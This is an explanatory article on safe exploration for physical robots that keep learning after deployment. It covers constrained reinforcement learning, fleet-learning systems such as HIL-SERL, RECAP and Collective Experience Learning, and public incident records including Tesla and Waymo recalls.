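# Safe exploration for physical robots that keep learning after deployment

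## What does it mean for a robot to keep learning after it ships?

Learning after deployment means that a robot's control program keeps changing after the robot starts work, using data that it or other robots collect on the job. Collecting this data sometimes means trying things whose outcome nobody can predict well. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot collect it without hurting people or breaking things. The subject draws on machine learning for ways to improve by trial and error, and on control engineering for ways to prove limits on what a machine will do.

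Few of today's robots keep learning after they ship. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and describes most deployed robots as single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars. Learning in the field matters for newer machines that have to handle objects their makers never saw.

### An arm, a box and a few definitions

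A robot arm in a warehouse might pick up boxes and put them on shelves while people work a few steps away. Amazon introduced something close to this in 2025 with Vulcan, an arm with force sensors that adjusts its grip to an item's size and shape and works alongside employees. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon stowing arm of much the same design. A single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million unique items, and new products arrive all the time, so the engineers cannot count on knowing an item's properties in advance.

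A gripper can fail a box by squeezing too softly, so that it slips, or too hard, so that it caves in. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, writes this as a pair of limits on the grip force F:

mg/ν < F < F_max

Here m is the object's mass, g is gravity, ν is the friction coefficient between finger and object, and F_max is the force that crushes the object. For a two-kilogram box and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the lower limit on grip force is about 39 newtons. If dust cuts the coefficient to 0.3, the lower limit rises to about 65 newtons, so any grip firm enough to hold a box that crushes at 60 newtons would crush it. When the box is unfamiliar, the arm has no value for either limit.

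Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what works by trial and error. The *state* is the situation the arm is in, such as where the box is and how hard the fingers are pressing. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as closing the fingers a little further. The *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number such as 1 for a box that reaches the shelf intact and 0 otherwise. One attempt from grasp to shelf is a *trial*, often called an episode in the literature. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counted a little less by a discount factor γ. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest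 expected return.

Suppose the arm has found that 45 newtons usually works. If it always uses 45, it will never learn that 35 holds the boxes just as well and crushes fewer of them. To find out, it has to try 35 and risk dropping a box. Trying actions whose results the robot cannot yet predict well, in order to learn from them, is called *exploration*. The simplest textbook rule, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. On this arm, a random action could be any force the motor can produce, even when someone's hand is near the arm's fingers.

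### Four kinds of change

Amazon writes that Vulcan "learns from its own failures". That phrase would fit several quite different arrangements, and they raise different safety questions.

An arm with a *fixed policy* can still behave differently from one box to the next. It squeezes harder when it senses a slip, but its program hasn't changed, and it would treat the same box in the same place the same way next year. Much of what looks like learning to an onlooker is this kind of response to sensor readings. Hudson and colleagues, for example, gave their arm a fixed set of behaviours for making space in a bin, such as sweeping items sideways, and each adjusts to force readings as it runs.

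An *adaptive controller* adjusts a few numbers in an equation that its designers chose. The designers must know the equation's form beforehand, and the controller estimates the unknown quantities in it, such as the mass of the box, while running (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, 2021). The estimates can improve quickly. In *Tracing Energy Flow* (2025), a robot that started from scratch, with touch as its only sense, was holding unknown objects for longer within one minute of interaction, while its estimates of their mass moved towards the true values. Brunke and colleagues warn that adaptive controllers tend to overfit to the latest observations and are not generally guaranteed to find the true values.

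The next case is the *policy that the maker retrains*. The robots run a frozen policy and record what happens, and the maker trains a new version on those records and sends it out. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a component of this sort in Amazon's Robin arms, which pick packages out of piles. The component estimates how likely a pick is to succeed, and Amazon trained it on data from real production.

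Lastly, in *continuous updating*, a policy keeps changing while the robots work. An early industrial example is *Picking a Conveyor Clean by an Autonomously Learning Robot* (2015). That robot began with a hand-written model and trained a second one on all the picks it had attempted so far. It retrained the second model after every 100 attempts in one experiment and every 10 seconds in another. Updating every 10 seconds produces 2,880 versions in an eight-hour shift, too many for a test department to check one by one. More recent projects pool experience from fleets, with 16 two-armed robots in *Learning while Deploying* (2026) and up to 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026).

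Mathematically, retraining and continuous updating differ only in degree. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, study vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. In each of M rounds, the robot performs K episodes of every task with the policy frozen, and then the policy is updated. This approaches ordinary online learning when K is one, and training on a fixed batch of records when M is one and K is large. A system's position on this scale matters a good deal for safety, because a pause between rounds provides an opportunity for testing.

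Retraining and continuous updating both count as learning after deployment. In either case, a warehouse arm may be running a program in June that did not exist when the arm was approved in January. A fixed policy does not count, however flexible it looks. Adaptive controllers mostly don't count either, provided their designers decided in advance which parameters may change and by how much, so that they can test the whole range before sale. Han's gripper does not clearly meet this condition, because it learns a statistical model of how each object responds to squeezing and has no short list of parameters to bound. It has handled raw tofu, marshmallows and rocks this way. But it learns only about the object it is holding, and it starts afresh with the next one.

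*VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is harder to classify. The parameters of its vision-language-action model never change in use, but the model keeps a memory of earlier attempts and the rewards they earned. Each new action depends on that memory, so the success rate rises with practice. The policy is fixed if we compare its stored parameters before and after, but it is learning if we ask whether the robot will do the same thing in the same situation tomorrow. The second test seems better because it concerns the robot's motions, which can hurt people, and no short list of numbers limits the behaviour the memory can produce. The choice of test also matters for regulation, since the EU's Machinery Regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it.

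### Keeping the limit apart from the goal

A reward for intact boxes doesn't penalize the robot for pinching someone's hand. The maker could subtract points for that, but enough intact boxes would then offset the penalty. The usual solution is a *constraint*, which is a limit stated separately from the reward, such as a maximum force. A *violation* is any event in which the robot crosses that limit, whether or not anyone is harmed.

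The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. It adds a cost c to the ordinary process, and a limit d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The sums are over the time steps t. Taking action aₜ in state sₜ gives a reward r and a cost c, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. For the arm, c could be 1 whenever the fingers exceed the force limit and 0 otherwise.

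Because the constraint applies to an average, an arm can satisfy it and still exceed the force limit on some boxes. Ignoring discounting, suppose that a gentle grip never exceeds the limit but drops some boxes, while a firm grip drops none but exceeds the limit in 2% of trials. If d is one violation per hundred trials, the best policy chooses between the grips at random, using each half the time. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that optimal policies in these problems may have to randomise like this. The arm then satisfies its constraint exactly, and by design it exceeds the force limit on average once in a hundred boxes.

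Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees about constraints into three levels. A limit on the average belongs to the weakest level, where the design only encourages the robot to stay within bounds. The middle level is a limit that holds with at least some probability p at each step. Even a high p can allow many mistakes. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes daily. With p at 99.9%, the guarantee would still allow ten a day.

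The strongest guarantee is that the robot will never cross a given limit at any step. Some limits need this guarantee. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of joint torque, where exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware irreversibly. But Brunke and colleagues stress that any such guarantee depends on the designers' assumptions. For the warehouse arm, the designers might assume that friction stays above 0.3 and that no hand moves faster than two metres per second. If a worker snatches at a falling box faster than that, the proof no longer applies. Real designs tend to mix levels of guarantee. A hard cap on the motor command is fairly easy to guarantee because the robot issues the command, but a minimum distance from a person's hand is harder because it depends partly on the person.

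The formula has another gap, because it describes the policy that learning should reach but not the policies the robot tries along the way. Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* accordingly distinguishes staying safe throughout training from having a safe policy by the end of it. The second, weaker aim may be enough for a robot trained in a laboratory. But a robot that learns at work never finishes training, so the people nearby are exposed to every intermediate policy.

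### What a simulator lets you skip

A program learning a video game can lose ten thousand times overnight and only has to restart after each loss. Liu's air-hockey robot trained on a real table for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, or one every 29 seconds, and needed a second robot arm with a vacuum gripper to reset the puck each time. Without such a helper, a person has to do the resetting. Training on the real table improved the robot's policy, which had scored 86% in simulation, from 12% to 71% on that table. Grasping is also slow to learn. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) ran some 1,500 physical trials with a multi-fingered hand, using the noise of each grasp as a sign of how gentle it was.

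Every trial also wears the robot's parts, so the process of learning makes some of what it has learned out of date. For example, as the gripper pads wear smooth, their friction coefficient ν falls, and the minimum grip force mg/ν that the arm calculated in January for holding an object of mass m is too low by June.

A robot that keeps learning also differs in kind from software that does, because it has bystanders. In the layout that Hudson and colleagues describe, one person feeds items to three robotic workcells. Someone who takes that job has agreed to work near a machine that does a task, but arguably hasn't agreed to stand near one that is trying something out to see what happens. Nobody will have asked for the consent of an electrician who comes in to fix the lights.

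The most basic difficulty is that a robot cannot undo its actions. Researchers worked on this part of the problem first, and the term "safe exploration" comes from that work.

### The history of the term

The phrase "safe exploration" goes back at least to 2008, when a group based mainly at Siemens wanted to use reinforcement learning on industrial plants. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) tested their ideas on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at every step a damaging vibration, the "humming", is multiplied by twice the fuel level, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. When the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming is at 1, the reward is high and the humming is about a tenth of what would count as fatal at that fuel level. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step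 from then on, the sixth step is fatal. Hans and colleagues called states like this, where a fatal step can no longer be avoided, supercritical. The states from which a robot can still avoid every violation if it acts correctly make up what engineers now call the *safe set*.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addresses mistakes that a robot can't undo. Exploration algorithms of the time assumed ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is eventually recoverable. But the paper notes that most physical systems would break before exploring much. It proposes that a robot explore only in ways that let it return to its starting point, whenever someone recalls it, with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so computing time can grow extremely fast as the problem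 gets larger. The paper therefore uses a stricter condition that a computer can check, even though the robot then explores less than it safely could.

Three years later, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the existing work into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores. They noted that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". Their definition requires safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but a robot that keeps learning after it ships does both at once, so it can't be safe in only one.

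The term "safe exploration" reached a wider public through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed it as a research problem and called it arguably the most studied of those it covered. Google Research (2016) introduced the paper with the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that real projects often got by with hard-coded rules, such as an override that makes a robot helicopter climb when it comes too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. They are poorly suited to a warehouse with a million kinds of item and people walking through it.

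## How do robots learn in the field today?

When robots learn on real hardware today, a person usually watches and can take over the controls. That person teaches the robot and prevents accidents. As fleets grow, paying someone to watch every robot becomes harder, and the newest systems have begun to learn without human corrections.

The robots learn in a loop. They attempt a task with the current policy, and a person or an image classifier labels each episode as a success or a failure. A central computer, the learner, uses the labelled episodes to adjust the policy and sends the new version back to the robots. Someone also has to reset the scene between episodes.

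A label at the end of an episode doesn't show which action caused the success or failure. If the arm drops a box on its way to the shelf, the cause may be a poor grip ten seconds earlier. Many systems therefore train a second neural network to estimate how well an episode is going. Engineers call this network a value function, or a critic if it also scores the action the robot is about to take.

### One robot at a time

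A single robot can learn a difficult task in an afternoon. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained robot arms to plug memory cards into a motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. An operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which are used to train a classifier to recognise success in camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises by itself, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.

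HIL-SERL explores by keeping its actions partly random. In each situation s, the policy π gives a range of possible actions a, and the learner adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ Q(s, a) ] + α H(π(·|s))

Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the actions are spread. The entropy term keeps the arm exploring, and α sets how much it counts.

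Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, although fitting a timing belt took six. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of each single task. Policies trained by imitation, in most cases with a comparable amount of human guidance, had an average success rate of about 50%.

The live corrections mattered a great deal. When Luo and colleagues supplied 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the arms inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted a car dashboard panel. With neither, they failed every trial of the three tasks in the comparison. Newer methods for single robots still involve a person. The arm in *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and learns from live corrections made with the same kind of mouse, and *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several projects that use such corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models.

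### Learning in rounds

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, applies the loop to a much larger policy. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a vision-language-action model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model stays frozen while the robots collect a batch of episodes. People label the outcomes, reset the scene and, in some episodes, take over to correct mistakes. The learner then trains a new version for the next round.

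RECAP's value function predicts how many more steps the task will take and writes this as a negative number, so that a higher value means less work left. Each step costs one point, and a failure costs many. From these numbers the learner calculates the *advantage* of a short run of actions:

A = (rewards during those actions) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so those actions saved about ten steps. RECAP labels actions as positive if their advantage exceeds a threshold and as negative otherwise, then trains the policy on both, with the labels attached. Once deployed, the robot gets the positive label as part of its instructions. This lets the policy learn from bad episodes without learning to repeat them. Human corrections always get the positive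 label, on the assumption that experts correct well.

Four robots folding T-shirts and shorts collected 300 episodes in each of two rounds, without corrections, and the number of garments folded per hour rose by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder. Each round took 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections, and output per hour fell after the first round, then reached double its original level after the second. The robots had to use the slower intermediate version to collect data for the second round. A robot that learns on the job will sometimes run a worse version than the one it had before.

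Amin and colleagues call RECAP's exploration "largely greedy", meaning that the robot mostly does what its policy already favours instead of deliberately trying alternatives. New behaviour comes from randomness in the policy and from people taking control of the robot. The researchers consider this reasonable when the initial policy already produces sensible actions. It presumably also makes the trials less hazardous than HIL-SERL's, which start with a mostly untrained policy.

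### Sixteen robots and one policy

A fleet gathers experience faster than one robot, and every robot can benefit from what happens to the others. In early 2026, Pan and colleagues introduced SOP (scalable online post-training). According to *Learning while Deploying* (May 2026), SOP connects a fleet to a learner in the cloud, and robots send in episodes and receive new versions of the policy without waiting for one another. The paper adds a reinforcement learning algorithm to this system.

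Four of the 16 robots restocked groceries. The other 12 worked in groups of three on longer tasks: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Four hours of operation produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The learner broadcast new weights every 50 training steps, and each robot switched to them between episodes. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, an episode took a median of 41 seconds to reach the learner, and new weights took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. The published algorithm doesn't test new weights before sending them to the fleet, so the robots first try each version while working.

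Before the robots started, the learner had trained on about 650 hours of recordings. In 188 of those hours, people deliberately steered the robots through failures and awkward situations, which is also exploration, but with a person controlling the arm.

If most ways of picking up a certain teacup fail but one works reliably, a learner that averages over all past attempts will give the situation a low value. To avoid this, *Learning while Deploying* keeps the whole distribution of scores that the critic gives to the actions tried in that situation. It uses a high point in this distribution, up to about the 90th percentile, as the situation's value. When the scores are widely spread, which suggests that the network's estimates are uncertain, it uses a lower point. With a more conventional single-number estimate, the score on the long tasks dropped from 0.91 to 0.78.

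To update the policy, the learner shifts probability towards actions with high scores:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

The reference probability comes from a fixed policy that only imitates people. The experiments set λ to 2, so an action with a score of 1 is multiplied by about 1.65 times as much as an action with a score of 0. If the imitating policy would never take an action, that action's probability is zero and stays zero after multiplication. A neural network only approximates this formula, but the design should keep the robots fairly close to what people have demonstrated.

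The average score was 0.95 across all eight tasks and 0.91 on the four long ones, compared with 0.79 on the long tasks before the online stage and 0.68 with imitation alone. The long-task scores are averages over the steps of a task, with half marks for a step that was clumsy or needed a second try, so 0.91 isn't the share of cocktails that came out right. If a cocktail took six steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, the robot would complete all six in only 57% of attempts.

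### Ninety-six robots without corrections

Corrections limit how large a fleet can grow, because someone has to be ready to take control. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, proposes a method called Collective Experience Learning to avoid this limit. People still provide the starting policy through demonstrations and corrections, which brought average success on five tasks to 81%. After that, the robots learn only from their own episodes, while operators label the outcomes and reset the scenes.

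The policy learns by imitating the fleet's successes, and the fleet's failures determine which successes it trains on most often. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches the successful episodes for the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trains on those stretches more often. For example, if one robot knocks over the lid while closing a phone box, the policy trains more on stretches where other robots closed the lid properly. In a test with 16 robots, switching off this search lowered the success rate at phone packaging from 86.7% to 64.2%.

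The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials per task on two robots that were not used in training. These trials measure reliability at the task, and 120 are far too few to rule out rare accidents. The hardest task was phone packaging, in which the robot puts five items into a box and closes it. Training with 96 robots raised the success rate on this task from 79.2% to 98.3%. Six people who did the same task by remote control averaged 75%.

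Small fleets could make the policy worse. The success rate on phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 70.8% after training with eight robots, and to 50.8% with four. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails. If so, a customer with only a few robots might do better to pool data with other customers than to let its robots learn alone.

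The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and produced 9,834 episodes. A local system fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Of the 30 incidents, 19 began with computers or the network, nine with hardware such as joints or batteries, and two with robots that weren't ready to start. The incidents interrupted work for 1.3% of the fleet's operating time, and the paper doesn't classify any of them as a safety violation.

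### Laboratory fleets and commercial robots

These fleets worked in conditions very different from ordinary commercial use. The 96 robots were at a single site built for data collection, where operators put everything back after each attempt. A shop or factory would not want to pay someone to unpack boxed phones so that a robot could try packing them again.

Physical Intelligence has come closer to everyday conditions. After training with RECAP, its policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. These runs are evidence that a robot can work in a home after learning from practice, but not that it can do the practising there.

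Amazon's package-picking arms are a commercial example of the slower kind of field learning, in which the maker retrains the robots. *Learning while Deploying* cites a research example, a 2023 project by Herzog and colleagues that used reinforcement learning on a fleet of mobile robots sorting waste in office buildings. Companies have little reason to publish details of learning loops that run on their customers' premises, so research papers are a poor guide to how common such loops are.

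### What kept the trials safe?

The most dependable protection in these systems comes from the low-level controller that carries out the policy's commands. For tasks that involve contact, Luo and colleagues used an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring were pulling it towards a target position. If something blocks the arm, it pushes harder the further it is from the target. The controller limits this distance, and therefore the spring's force, whatever the policy commands. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of two centimetres, for example, the force would be at most 20 newtons. Safety filters build on the same idea of protection that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

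The operator with the mouse can prevent problems that develop slowly, such as an arm jamming a part into a slot, but some motions are too fast to correct. Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical for the Jenga task and gave the learner 30 demonstrations to start from. On fast tasks like this one, the policy also commanded forces directly, without the protection of the spring-like controller.

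Another approach is to limit the exploration itself. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used RLT as a comparison method. In RLT, a small network adjusts the actions of a frozen vision-language-action model. On most tasks, this network could shift an arm command by at most 0.2 on a normalised scale, and it could not change the gripper commands. A bound like this keeps new behaviour close to old behaviour, but it doesn't prevent a collision if the old behaviour would hit someone who has just walked up to the table.

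The fleets relied mainly on their operators for safety. In *Learning while Deploying*, people could take over whenever they judged it necessary. During the 96-robot run, operators "monitored robot safety" alongside their other duties. An average of 65 robots worked at once, but the paper doesn't give the number of people watching them. Neither fleet paper reports a speed limit, a force limit or a rule for keeping bystanders away. *Learning from Fleet Experience* mentions a triggered joint limit, but only as an example of a fault that interrupts data collection.

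An attentive operator matters even more because the policies can be slow to react. In *Learning while Deploying*, each robot carries out 30 actions over one second before the policy computes new ones from fresh images. A hand moving at two metres per second travels two metres in that time. Cloud servers sent the actions to the 96 robots, and most of these messages took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, including any waiting. The system discards actions that arrive after a robot's control program has crashed and restarted, so that the arm doesn't move based on an outdated view of the scene.

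The rewards did little to encourage care. RECAP subtracts a point for every step, and HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, so both favour speed. HIL-SERL's policies averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation learning, and *Learning while Deploying* cut about 24 seconds from its long tasks. Some of this gain comes from hesitating less, but a faster-moving arm also hits harder. None of these rewards includes a separate penalty for hitting something.

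*Learning from Fleet Experience* counted some kinds of damage as task failures. In its test trials, a robot failed if it poked the table while assembling a stool or moved a vase by more than two centimetres. Rules like these make avoiding damage part of the definition of success, but they cover only the damage that the designers thought of. They also treat knocking over a vase as no worse than failing to put a flower in it.

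The published results contain almost no measurements of harm. *Learning while Deploying* acknowledges that its framework "does not explicitly model execution safety", and neither fleet paper counts violations, near misses or injuries. For HIL-SERL, the closest thing to a measurement is that the motherboard still booted after the robot assembled it. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that training did not damage the parts.

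Some papers record how much of the time people were in control. In HIL-SERL's training curves, that share falls to zero as the policy improves. In the RLT comparison runs, it was between 20% and 80%, depending on the task. These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about safety because they combine takeovers to prevent a collision with takeovers to demonstrate a neater grip. Operators could record the reason each time they take over. This would take little effort and would give the first direct estimate of how often a learning robot comes close to doing harm.

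## What has gone wrong with learned robots so far?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a robot injuring someone because it was exploring after deployment. Most publicly known incidents involve robots running fixed software, or robots whose makers haven't said what they were running. Incidents involving road vehicles are the best documented, because US regulators can compel car companies to explain what went wrong.

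Incidents fall into three classes, based on the role learning played. In the first, the robot was *learning at the time*, collecting trials to improve its policy. In the second, it was running a *fixed learned policy*, which was produced by machine learning but was no longer changing. In the third, learning played *no known part*, because the robot followed a script or because nobody has published the cause. A car that gets software updates still has a fixed policy if its software doesn't change between them.

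### Humanoids on video

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in Urumqi, in north-western China. The robot, a Unitree G1, weighs over 30 kilograms. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, reports that it was performing a pre-programmed kung-fu routine and that the boy had apparently come within its reach. The organisers said he was not seriously injured and didn't need hospital treatment. Kowal cites no official investigation, so this account relies on a video and the organisers' statements.

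Learning played no known part in the kick. A learned controller may have kept the robot balanced, but nothing suggests that the robot was trying out a new movement. A barrier around the stage would have protected the boy whether engineers had written the routine by hand or trained it. Kowal also mentions a video that spread in March, in which a humanoid hit a child in the face during a dance show, again without serious injury.

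In August 2026, a humanoid on a practice run for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing sprinted past the finish line, hit a padded wall and fell over backwards as sparks burst from its hip. The run was not a machine-learning training session. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm the video, although footage from several angles suggests that the crash was real. The video would look much the same whether the cause was a badly trained policy, a sensor that missed the finish line or too little track to stop in. Without a published cause, this crash also belongs among the incidents in which learning played no known part.

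### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. In November 2025 he sued the company in federal court, claiming that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. In the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door.

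According to Gruendel's complaint, the robot moved at superhuman speed in a July 2025 impact test and hit with twenty times the force that people begin to find painful. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure AI replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his claims "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court.

These are one side's allegations, and the passages Gizmodo quotes don't show what the policy was doing when the robot hit the refrigerator. So this case, too, has no known connection to learning. But if the impact figures are right, they matter for exploration, because a random action could hit with the same force.

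### Tesla's false alarms

Cars with automated driving are robots too, and their makers regularly send new software to whole fleets. When a US company recalls vehicles over a safety defect, it must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports give software versions and a dated history of what the company knew.

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to customers testing its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system. Drivers knew the release as FSD Beta 10.3, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. By the next morning, customers were reporting collision warnings and emergency braking when there was nothing to avoid.

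Tesla explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The cars' computers had two chips, one of which slept during certain parking modes. When a car woke from one of these modes, the new software could break communication between the chips. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran less consistently. As a result, the system sometimes calculated negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which could trigger the brakes.

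The cars' learned networks were fixed, so no car was learning on its own. Tesla's engineers had introduced the fault in the ordinary software around the networks. Testing only the networks would probably have missed it, because it occurred only after a particular sequence of events in the whole car. The same could happen to a warehouse arm if an update changed how often its policy received camera images.

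Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, went back to an older version, or did both. It began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes. The problem stayed small because Tesla had released the update only to an early-access group and could roll it back. But switching off emergency braking removed a protection drivers might have needed that weekend.

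Another Tesla recall concerned software that worked as designed. An earlier update had let cars roll through some all-way stop junctions without stopping completely, under certain conditions. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* announced that the company would remove the feature starting in early February 2022. Testing a new version against its maker's own specification can't catch a problem like this, because the specification itself is wrong.

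### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped or slowed for such a bus but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem, until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then moved to clear the way, even though children might be about to cross the road.

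Again, no car was learning by itself. Waymo's engineers changed the prediction method, and every car ran the new version until the company replaced it. The recall report does not specify what kind of method changed, but Waymo has long used neural networks for this kind of prediction, so the case fits best among the fixed learned policies. After the change, a rule in another part of the system began to produce a dangerous result. When a robot's policy changes, its maker therefore has to retest behaviour that the update was not meant to affect.

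The first known event was on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo sent a fix in stages to all 3,067 affected vehicles. The rollout began 44 days after the first known event, whereas Tesla had started sending its correction within two days. People inside a car notice at once when it brakes for no reason, but a driverless car that passes a bus gives no such signal, because its software has classified the manoeuvre as correct. A robot that learns from its own success labels could miss its errors in the same way, and might even record them as examples to repeat.

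When Waymo filed its recall report in December, it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The violations continued after the fix, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix had reached every car.

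One of these later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was picking up students. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published the account in March. But if the car acted on the worker's answer, better bus-handling software might not have helped. The incident also shows that remote workers can introduce errors as well as prevent them.

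The fix is hard to judge from the number of incidents alone. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If, for illustration, these 25 were the only violations and 13 came after the fix, the 12 before it would have happened in about two months, or six a month, and the 13 after it over almost a year, or little more than one a month. The monthly rate could therefore have fallen sharply even if most incidents came after the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

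Waymo has also reduced risk without waiting for new software. In one 2026 recall, the cars might slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. While engineers worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and updated their maps. In another recall, over closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. A factory could similarly keep a robot whose behavior is in doubt away from people until its maker has corrected the policy.

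The clearest case of injury in these records also involves a driverless Waymo car, which struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. The car was running a fixed version of its software, which was not necessarily to blame. A human driver might also have hit the child, perhaps at a higher speed.

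### Robots that were learning at the time

The few reports of damage during learning come from research papers. *Learning from Fleet Experience* doesn't attribute the nine hardware faults in its 96-robot run to exploration, and ordinary wear could explain them. Researchers could check this by running the same robots on a frozen policy for a day and comparing fault counts.

The cases in this small class all come from laboratories and data-collection sites, where trained operators watch the robots. None involves a robot that was learning among customers or passers-by.

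### What the records leave out

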